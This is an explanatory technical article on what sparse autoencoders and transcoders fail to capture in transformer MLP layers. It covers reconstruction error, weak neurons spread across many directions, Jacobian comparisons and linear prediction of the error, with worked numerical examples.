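# What sparse dictionaries miss in MLP layers: weak, widely spread computation and reconstruction error

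## What does a sparse dictionary leave out of an MLP layer?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Since 2023, much of this research on language models has used sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a large learned set of directions. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it approximates a vector inside the model as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. The method is popular because people can often tell what a direction represents by looking at the text that activates it.

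The sum of the dictionary's directions never exactly equals the activation vector, and nobody has fully explained the remainder. It may be mostly rare concepts that a larger dictionary would capture, but it may also include computation that no small set of directions can represent. The second possibility matters most for MLP layers, where much of the model's computation takes place.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

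A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Attention layers add information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP layer so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

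In its standard form an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each neuron reads a direction by taking the dot product of x with its own row of W₁, which measures how far x points that way. It then adds its offset and applies σ to get its activation. The simplest σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then writes a direction, which is its own column of W₂ multiplied by the activation. The layer's output is the sum of what all its neurons write, plus b₂. Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated version in which each neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results, but still writes only one.

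Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and so has to spread each feature across many neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

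Recent work has also made single neurons look more promising as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 200 MLP neurons accounted for almost all of the preference, about as few units as a sparse dictionary needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran an automated test of readability on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Neurons scored about as well as dictionary units when the test sampled only each neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. So neurons are hard to read mainly because of their weaker activations, which are also the ones a sparse method discards first.

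### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to rebuild a vector from a few active units called latents:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of the matrix E) that switches it on and a decoder direction (a column of D) that it writes. The list z holds the strengths of all the latents, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x. Training minimises

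‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term is a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making the latents any sparser.

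This penalty also weakens latents that should be active, which makes the reconstruction too small. Two other activation functions, TopK and JumpReLU, avoid most of this problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so training needs only the squared error. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets values below it to zero. It is typically trained with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It is often between ten and a few hundred, even when the dictionary has millions of latents.

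A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

TC(x) = Dz + c, with z = ReLU(Ex + b)

and train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder is itself an MLP, wider than the original and with far fewer units active at once. Its latents are about as easy to interpret as an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. One transcoder latent in GPT-2 small responds to word endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it appears to respond to Eastern European surnames.

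Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. The direct effect of one latent on a later one is the earlier latent's strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input. The effect of one SAE latent on another across an MLP can't be calculated this way, because it passes through all the neurons in between.

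A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole model. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ is a sum over latents from layers 1 through ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and compared the most likely next token before and after. The two models agreed on half of the test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident, but the transcoder clearly still misses a good deal of what the MLPs compute.

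### What the error is, in numbers

Take a target vector of four numbers, y = (3, 4, 3, 1), and a dictionary in which two latents are active.

- Latent A writes the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) with strength 5, which gives (3, 4, 0, 0).
- Latent B writes the direction (0, 0, 1, 0) with strength 2, which gives (0, 0, 2, 0).

The reconstruction is their sum, (3, 4, 2, 0). The error is the target minus the reconstruction, (0, 0, 1, 1), and its squared length is 2.

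Whether a squared error of 2 is large depends on how much there was to explain. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average vector. If the average here is zero, the squared error of that guess is the squared length of y, 9 + 16 + 9 + 1 = 35, so the FVU is 2/35, or about 0.057. In practice, both squared errors are averaged over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than guessing the average, and above 1 means worse. The FVU rose above 1 when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and applied no correction.

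The two 1s in the error have different causes. Latent B writes along the third coordinate, but with strength 2 instead of the correct 3. No active latent writes along the fourth coordinate, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show why. A single missing latent would explain the error there, and so would a thousand tiny contributions that add up to 1.

### Error in a representation and error in a computation

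The same four numbers mean different things for the two kinds of dictionary. An SAE takes y as input and reconstructs it, so its error is the part of a representation that it did not reconstruct. A transcoder predicts y from the MLP's input alone, so its error is the part of the MLP's computation that it did not reproduce.

An SAE trained on an MLP's output and a transcoder for that MLP both try to produce the same vector, so their errors can be compared directly. In the comparisons so far, transcoders have done at least as well as SAEs, even though the SAE receives that vector as its input. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both kinds on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model, with the same architecture and training set-up. At equal L0, the transcoders did as well or slightly better in all six places tested. The gap is wider in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a transformer built so that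 each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its decoder directions were closer to the true ones. However, this test suits sparse dictionaries unusually well, because an MLP built this way has no dense part that they could fail to capture.

An SAE on the residual stream is a less direct way to study an MLP. It reconstructs the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so its error need not come from any particular MLP, or from an MLP at all. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show how the MLP computes its output from its input.

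The best-known evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream, so it suggests what to look for in an MLP layer but does not measure what a dictionary leaves out there. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from its input, but its main experiments use residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The best-known results on dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, also concern residual-stream SAEs.

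A transcoder with a small error on ordinary text also may not work the way the MLP does, because it can still respond quite differently when the input shifts. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

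### Dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" in two senses for what dictionaries leave unexplained. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), meant features too rare for a dictionary to find. Anthropic's dictionary of 13 million latents had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Anthropic's model Claude also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah concluded that the model probably has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had found. Engels and colleagues use the term for all of the unexplained variance. This broader sense is safer while researchers disagree about what that variance contains.

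There are four main candidates for those contents, and they can all be present at once:

- Features not yet learned, which the model represents but for which the dictionary has no latent.
- A dense component, present on most tokens and spread over too many directions for a few latents to carry.
- Introduced error, which the dictionary creates itself by giving a latent the wrong direction or the wrong strength, as with latent B above.
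- Features that occupy several dimensions or a curved surface, such as a circle of weekdays on which "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, so that a dictionary of single directions needs many neighbouring latents to cover them.

Researchers have split the reconstruction error into a part that a linear map of the input can predict and a nonlinear remainder. They have also fitted scaling laws with a floor, beyond which larger dictionaries would not reduce the error, and included the error as separate nodes in graphs of a model's circuits. It is still an open question whether any of what the dictionary misses is real computation made of many small parts.

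Of the candidates, a dense component comes closest to weak, widely spread computation, but density alone doesn't show that it is computation. Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for their error floor, and noise is dense without being useful to the model. The missing part counts as computation only if later layers use it.

For a sparse dictionary to miss it, weak computation also has to be spread across neurons whose proportions change from token to token. Suppose that a thousand neurons are weakly active on a token and each writes a vector of length 0.1, all at right angles. Their sum has a squared length of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, the same as a single neuron writing a vector of length about 3.2. A dictionary with 64 active latents, each a copy of one of those neurons, would recover 0.64 of the 10 and miss nearly 94%. But if the thousand neurons always kept the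 same proportions, their sum would point the same way on every token, and one latent could capture all of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski, whose study covers only strong activations, say they have no way yet to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

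## Is part of an MLP's work spread over many weakly active neurons?

Suppose an MLP's output on one token is the sum of 2,020 contributions, all at right angles to each other. Twenty have length 1 and the other 2,000 have length 0.1. The large ones have a combined squared length of 20 × 1² = 20, and so do the small ones, at 2,000 × 0.1² = 20. The small contributions therefore make up half of the output's squared length, even though each one looks negligible.

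A dictionary that perfectly captures the 20 large contributions still leaves half of the squared length unexplained. Adding one small contribution reduces the error by 0.01, or 0.025% of the total squared length of 40. Halving the remaining error takes 1,000 more active latents, and halving it again takes another 500.

Training with a sparsity penalty wouldn't add latents for the small contributions. Under the penalty λ‖z‖₁, the best strength for a latent whose true contribution has length a is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a contribution of length 1 loses a tenth of its strength, and any contribution of length 0.1 or less is reduced to zero.

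Small contributions cause this problem only if they also point in many directions. If the 2,000 small contributions all lay along one line, each pointing forwards or backwards at random, their sum would still have an average squared length of 20. But two latents could represent that sum, one for each direction along the line.

Real neurons complicate this arithmetic because their output directions overlap. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons writing into a residual stream of only 2,560 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles, and their outputs may partly cancel. If a strong neuron writes 3 along some direction and fifty weak ones together write −2.5 along it, the true output is 0.5. Keeping only the strong neuron gives 3, which is further from the true output than 0 would be. So to find out how much the weak neurons matter, researchers have to remove them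 and see what changes.

Weak activity is common. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activations of one neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides, close to a Laplace distribution. If every neuron in the layer followed the same Laplace distribution, the 64 most strongly active neurons on a token would account for only about 12% of the total squared activation. The true share is probably higher, because some neurons are typically much more active than others. In layer 17, the neurons' mean squared activations span four orders of magnitude.

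### Keeping only the strongest neurons

FVU measures how well a method reproduces an MLP's output. To measure how much a replacement changes the model's predictions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original model's probability that the next token is t, Q(t) is the altered model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The KL divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

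Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP at each token, usually between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because a gated neuron responds to different inputs for each sign. On Gemma 3 4B, these pruned MLPs did badly, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. This agreed with an earlier result from Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons above a threshold did worse than transcoders on both measures.

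Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may partly explain the high FVU. Normalising rescales a vector to a standard length, so it would lengthen a pruned output that was too short and amplify any errors in it. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is probably why the FVU exceeded 1.

They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output y:

ŷ = Wy + b

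The map initially changes nothing, and is then trained to lower both the FVU and the KL divergence. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the FVU stayed much higher than theirs. Extra terms, including a skip connection from the layer's input, lowered the FVU further but did not improve the KL divergence. The pattern was the same in the other models tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. So the corrected neurons reproduce the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder does, but they disturb the model's predictions less. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

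This result's implications for the weak neurons are less clear. The simplest explanation is that they barely matter for predicting the next token, so dropping them worsens only the reconstruction.

Another possibility is that the map restores much of what the weak neurons contribute. A strong neuron that used to write the direction d now writes Wd. If a few hundred weak neurons tend to accompany it in fixed proportions, W can add their combined output to its direction. The offset b can supply anything that the weak neurons write on every token. W is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix, so it has about 6.6 million weights per layer. The map can't restore weak activity that varies independently of the strong neurons, which a sparse dictionary would also miss.

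The comparison also favors the map, because it was trained partly on the KL divergence. It could therefore learn to adjust an MLP's output in ways that correct the final prediction even where the output stays wrong. The transcoders were trained to reproduce MLP outputs, so they had no such opportunity.

One side experiment suggests that the training objective is not the whole explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a transcoder in which each latent belongs to one neuron and can switch on only when that neuron is among the strongest in its layer. They compared it with a transcoder whose latents were only initialized to neuron directions. The constrained version had a higher FVU but a slightly lower KL divergence, so the two measures can disagree about which transcoder is better even without a KL-trained map. The difference was small, though, and attaching the same trainable map to an ordinary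 transcoder would be a better test.

Doing better than a transcoder is also a low standard. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer model matched the model's output on only half of the harder prompts. The neurons left after pruning could therefore do better than a transcoder and still omit activity that matters.

### How the MLP responds to small changes

Shabalin and Piotrowski's other main test compares the transcoder's Jacobian, its table of slopes, with the MLP's. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over the active latents, in which each latent adds the product of its decoder direction d and its encoder direction e:

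J = Σ d eᵀ

The researchers compare the two matrices by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity between the lists. The similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B was measured with a transcoder from Gemma Scope 2, Google's open collection of dictionaries.

They then separated out the latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These neuron-aligned latents reached 0.3 on their own, and the rest reached only about 0.05. With a slightly looser cut-off of 0.6, neuron-aligned latents made up only about 9% of this transcoder's latents but 64% of its activations.

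The square of the cosine similarity between two matrices is the share of one matrix's squared norm that the best rescaled copy of the other accounts for. A similarity of 0.3 therefore corresponds to 9% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian, and 0.05 to 0.25%. By this measure, a transcoder with a similarity of 0.3 misses 91% of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

To interpret the 0.05, Shabalin and Piotrowski reason that a latent outside the neuron-aligned group could represent a combination of a few neurons or a diffuse combination of many. In either case, they argue, it should improve the match between the Jacobians if it models something real in the MLP. The latents outside the neuron-aligned group barely improve the match. So if the MLP contains diffuse computation, the transcoder has mostly failed to capture it, but the test doesn't show whether the MLP contains any.

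Another result from the same test does suggest that the MLP's response involves many directions. With 47 active latents, roughly its average, this transcoder has a Jacobian of rank 47 at most, while the MLP's is a full 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. The researchers therefore calculated how closely any matrix of such low rank could match the MLP's Jacobian. In late layers, an equal number of the strongest neurons, without any trained correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to that limit. At layer 22, this would put the neurons at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, or 16% to 25% of the squared norm. If the limit is not far above that, even the best few dozen directions leave out much of the MLP's response.

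A neuron can respond strongly to a change in its input while contributing almost nothing to the current output. A gated neuron's activation is σ(g) × u, where g and u are the dot products of the input with the neuron's two weight vectors. If one neuron has g = 3 and u = 0.01, and another has g = 3 and u = 3, their activations are about 0.03 and 9, a ratio of 300, because σ(3) is close to 3 in these models. The slope of the activation with respect to u is σ(g), which is about 3 for both neurons. The second neuron also has a slope of about 3 with respect to g. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the second neuron's overall slope is only about 1.4 times the first's.

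The missing 91% may therefore belong largely to neurons that are nearly inactive on the given token. This matters more for predicting what the MLP would do if its input changed than for explaining what it just did. The comparison also weights all directions of input change equally, including those in which ordinary text rarely moves the input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they studied only strong activations and tested only the response to very small changes, not to larger interventions. They also say that, from informal inspection, weak activations may be at least as interpretable as strong ones.

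One of their measurements is tentative evidence that transcoders pick up some fairly weak neurons. When a neuron-aligned latent was the most active latent on a token, its neuron typically ranked about 12th in the layer. When such a latent was the 32nd most active, its neuron typically ranked about 250th, so keeping only the top 64 neurons would often remove it.

### Two cases in which other units share a neuron's work

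The latents that don't closely match a neuron may still matter. Feucht and colleagues had tied 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to addition, and Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that correspond to them. In one transcoder for this layer, with about 131,000 latents, they found 63 that closely matched one of the neurons and 24 that matched one only loosely. Removing the contributions of the 24 loose matches had no noticeable effect on the model's accuracy at addition. Removing those of the 63 close matches cut accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing those of all 87 cut it to 30.6%.

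The researchers treat the loose matches as artefacts of incomplete training, but their results make this doubtful. If the 24 latents were irrelevant, removing them along with the other 63 should not have caused a further loss of 45 percentage points. It seems more likely that each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, in which case removing one group at a time would underestimate how much each contributes. The same could be true of weak neurons.

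In a further experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed how an MLP can perform a neuron's function without having that neuron. They trained new gated MLPs, with no sparsity constraint, to imitate the one in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. Some had far fewer neurons than the original.

- The full-width copy had an FVU of 0.023, and 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it.
- The copy with an eighth of the neurons had an FVU of 0.152, and fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close match.

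The narrow copy therefore reproduced about 85% of the variance while matching almost none of the original neurons.

The researchers followed one original neuron, which responds to opening parentheses, in a copy with a quarter of the neurons. It had no close match there, but the copy wrote more along this neuron's output direction on the right tokens. Several punctuation neurons together produced this effect. A neuron for em dashes made the largest helpful contribution, while a neuron that responds to parentheses contributed in the wrong direction. None of the helpful neurons had a direction close to the original neuron's.

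This is real computation shared among imperfectly matched neurons, with some cancellation, and it emerged although the training objective didn't explicitly require it. But it involved a handful of influential neurons in a copy that had too little capacity. It makes diffuse computation in the original MLP more plausible but doesn't show that it exists there.

### Sparse circuits among raw neurons

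Research on specific behaviours points towards small sets of neurons. The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement are a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured the difference m between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and defined the faithfulness of a circuit C as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

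Here m(M) is the score difference in the whole model, m(C) is the difference when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is the difference when no neuron does. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the preference. They also ran the reverse test, disabling the circuit and leaving all other neurons working. The same formula should then give a value close to 0.

With about 200 neurons, both tests gave almost perfect results. In the reverse test, which is more informative here, the preference for the right verb form almost disappeared without the 200 strong neurons. It should have survived if thousands of weak neurons together supported it.

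The result also depends on which units the circuit is built from. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the individual numbers of each MLP's output vector instead of its neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. Because each neuron writes to many of those numbers, a dense output vector can come from only a few active neurons, so it is not evidence that the computation is spread over many.

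The conclusion is limited because they set each neuron outside the circuit to its average over the dataset, which freezes the weak neurons without removing them. They used the average because setting a neuron to zero could put the model in a state that it never normally reaches. If a neuron's contribution averages 0.1 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, freezing it at its average keeps about 96% of its mean square. The sentences also came from four templates, so the averages included everything that sentences from the same template have in common. The experiment therefore shows that few neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, but not how many the model needs to process the rest of the sentence.

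*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes even smaller groups, communities of seven to nine neurons. One handles the plural "-s", another the choice between "there is" and "there are", and a third the copying of words from the prompt. The tests cover every subset of each community and measure the KL divergence from the original prediction. But they keep a set of "always on" neurons working throughout and use only prompts on which the whole community had already proved necessary and sufficient. The small count therefore leaves out whatever the always-on neurons contribute.

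Arithmetic seems to need more neurons. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), the researchers had to keep 4,587 neurons, roughly 1% of the model's total, to reach an 80% success rate on addition with all the others set to their averages. About 700 of the neurons they kept supplied 80% of the group's direct effect on the answer. On average, each of these had about 22 times the effect of one of the remaining 3,900 or so. This is the clearest long tail in any of these circuits, but most of the effect still comes from the stronger neurons.

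Methods for finding circuits can also leave out such a tail. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top answers. That left 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The cut-off would have excluded neurons that each supplied 0.1%, even if there were a thousand of them.

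### Setting weak activations to zero

Engineers study weak neurons because a model runs faster if it can skip them. Their experiments cover a wider range of tasks than the circuit studies and usually set the skipped neurons to zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. On each token, they kept the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations added up to a chosen share of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. They applied this rule to every layer at once, without using a trained map to correct the result, and measured accuracy on nine standard tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

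The table gives the largest share of neurons that could be set to zero while keeping 99% of the original accuracy. Multiplying the remaining share by the layer's width gives the average number of neurons left.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Zeroed, base model | Left, base model | Zeroed, instruction-tuned | Left, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 | 50% | 3,500 |
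| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 | 63% | 3,800 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 | 79% | 3,300 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 | 84% | 3,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 | 62% | 5,500 |

Szatkowski and colleagues emphasise that larger models tolerate more sparsity, and infer that these models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. However, the number of neurons left per layer rises with size in the base Gemma models, from about 3,400 to 5,600, and stays near 3,500 in the instruction-tuned ones. All of these counts are far higher than the few dozen to few hundred latents that a typical dictionary uses.

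These counts may overstate how many neurons the models need, because the rule ranks neurons by activation alone, without accounting for the length of the vector each one writes. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on how many neurons a model can do without.

However, accuracy is an insensitive measure, because a model can become much less certain of an answer and still choose it. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is more sensitive because it depends on the probability the model gives each actual next token. An increase of 0.3 in the average loss raises perplexity by 35%.

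*Prox* (2026) introduces a method for skipping the neurons likely to matter least on each token, and reports perplexity on Wikipedia text when the model skips 40% to 70% of its neurons. For Gemma 3 12B, perplexity rose a lot while accuracy on standard tasks stayed high. So in at least this model, weak neurons affect the prediction of ordinary text in a way that doesn't show up in the accuracy figures in the table.

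The results also depend on which neurons a method skips. At 50% and 60% sparsity, CATS and COUNTDOWN often caused large increases in perplexity, while perplexity rose less with *Prox*. A bad result at a given sparsity can therefore mean that the method skipped the wrong neurons, not that the model needs more active neurons.

These results fit best with the idea that the weak neurons' combined output matters, but that a linear map can compute much of it from the strong neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski could reduce Gemma 3 4B to a few dozen neurons per layer only with a trained correction, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues had to keep about 4,200 without one. The two studies used different measures, so the gap is not exact.

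Some of that output may also be the same on every token. Setting a neuron to zero removes its average contribution along with the part that depends on the input, and a single fixed vector could replace all those averages. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by setting neurons to their averages instead, but they tested only one grammatical choice. The sparsity experiments, which set neurons to zero, cover much more of what a model does. Setting the weak neurons to their averages and measuring the loss on ordinary text would show how much the model relies on the part of their output that changes from token to token.

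## How much of the error can a linear map of the input predict?

In the neuron experiments, a linear map seemed able to recover much of the weak neurons' output from the strong neurons' output. Researchers have also used linear maps to study the reconstruction error of dictionaries. If a linear map can predict this error from the dictionary's input, the error has a regular structure whose source is worth investigating.

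The main evidence is Engels and colleagues' finding that a linear map of the input predicts much of the error of residual-stream SAEs. But ordinary mistakes by the dictionary can produce the same result, so we can't infer much from it about whether the activations have a dense component. For MLP layers, the closest evidence comes from skip transcoders, which learn a linear map and sparse latents together.

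### Predicting the error's length and direction

Engels and colleagues used 329 openly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and, at some layers, come in many widths (numbers of latents) and L0 values. The Llama SAEs use TopK with 50 active latents. The procedure for each SAE had four steps:

1. They ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and kept the activations after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more accurately. This gave about 247,000 activations.
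2. They calculated the error on each activation, e = x − S(x), where S(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of x.
3. On a random 150,000 of the activations, they fitted two linear regressions. One predicts the error's squared length, ‖e‖² ≈ a·x + a₀, where a is a vector of weights. The other predicts the whole error vector, e ≈ Bx + b₀, where B is a matrix.
4. On the remaining 97,000, they measured R², the share of the target's variance that the regression predicts. For the error vector, they averaged R² over the coordinates.

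The activations have fewer than 5,000 coordinates, so each regression had at least 30 examples per weight. Overfitting is therefore not a serious concern, especially because the test used separate activations.

| | Squared length of the error | Error vector |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 70% to 95% | 15% to 72% |
| Effect of more latents | Lower R² | Lower R² |
| Effect of a higher L0 | Usually higher R² | Lower R² |

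The paper's abstract gives figures of about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Both are within the ranges in the table, but they describe the SAEs whose errors are more predictable. "About half" fits, for example, an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal. R² for the error vector falls as SAEs get wider, so "about half" would be too high for many of the larger ones.

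Among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, R² for the squared length was low in the first few layers, rose quickly to between 80% and 95%, and fell steeply in the last few.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error's length from simpler quantities than the full activation: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss on the token. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, all of these did much worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. So the error's length depends on what the activation represents, not just on which token the model is reading or how large the activation is. They didn't run similar comparisons for the error vector.

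A linear function can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of features that are each either absent or present at a fixed strength. For example, if one feature adds 2 to the first coordinate when present and another adds 3 to the second, the squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present. The linear function 2x₁ + 3x₂ equals it in each case. Engels and colleagues prove this for perpendicular features and argue that it holds approximately for nearly perpendicular ones. They also find that a linear function of x predicts the squared length of x itself almost perfectly.

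A dense component might not behave this way. Reversing a vector leaves its length unchanged but flips the sign of its dot product with a. So if a dense component is equally likely to point in any direction and its opposite, a linear regression can't use its direction to predict its length. The high R² for length therefore suggests that random noise of this kind makes up only a small part of the variation in the error's size. It doesn't rule out a dense component that usually points the same way, or one whose size depends on the features present.

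### Is the linear map only correcting shrinkage?

SAE reconstructions tend to have smaller norms than their inputs, which would make the error predictable for an uninteresting reason. If an SAE returned 0.9x for every input x, its error would be 0.1x, and a linear map would predict all of it.

The SAEs for Gemma 2 return vectors about 10% shorter than x. If the linear map only corrected this shrinkage, its prediction would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 and concluded that the map does more than undo shrinkage.

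Their check rules out uniform shrinkage, but not shrinkage that affects some directions more than others. Suppose x is (3, 1, 1, 1) and the SAE keeps the first coordinate but halves the rest, returning (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This reconstruction is 10% shorter than x, and the error, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with x. On this activation, the SAE would match both measured figures. If it halved the same three coordinates on every token, a linear map of x could predict its error perfectly. Some unevenness is likely in practice, because a limit on the number of active latents tends to remove weak contributions first.

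### The part that the map can't predict

The linear error is the map's prediction, Bx + b₀, and the nonlinear error is what remains. To measure the remainder, Engels and colleagues add the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and calculate how much of the activation is still unexplained:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, S(x) + Bx + b₀)

Here R² is the share of the variance of x that the corrected reconstruction explains. The ordinary FVU is a share of the same variance, so the two can be compared directly. If the error averages zero and R² is calculated over all coordinates together, then

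R² for the error vector = 1 − nonlinear FVU / FVU

For example, an SAE with an FVU of 0.24 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.12 has an R² of 50%. A wider SAE with an FVU of 0.18 and the same nonlinear FVU has an R² of only 33%, even though the unpredictable part of its error is no larger. Something like this happens in the middle layers of Gemma 2, where the nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant as SAEs with similar L0 get wider.

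### Why a predictable error is weak evidence of a dense component

An SAE's nonlinear error is partly a function of the SAE's own output, as Engels and colleagues point out. That makes these results harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues do not draw the stronger conclusion below, but it follows from their definitions.

The error is x − S(x). The best linear prediction of a difference is the difference between the best linear predictions of its two terms. A linear map of x can predict x perfectly, by copying it. Let L(x) be the best linear prediction of S(x). The linear error is then x − L(x), and the nonlinear error is

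[x − S(x)] − [x − L(x)] = L(x) − S(x)

The activation x cancels out, so the nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of x. The nonlinear FVU therefore measures how nonlinear the SAE is, relative to the variance of the activations.

A useless SAE can therefore have a perfectly predictable error. If an SAE had no latents and always returned the average activation, its error would be x minus a constant, and R² would be 100%, higher than for any SAE that Engels and colleagues tested. This may also help explain why R² for the error vector falls as width and L0 increase, since SAEs with more latents, or more active ones, reconstruct more of the input.

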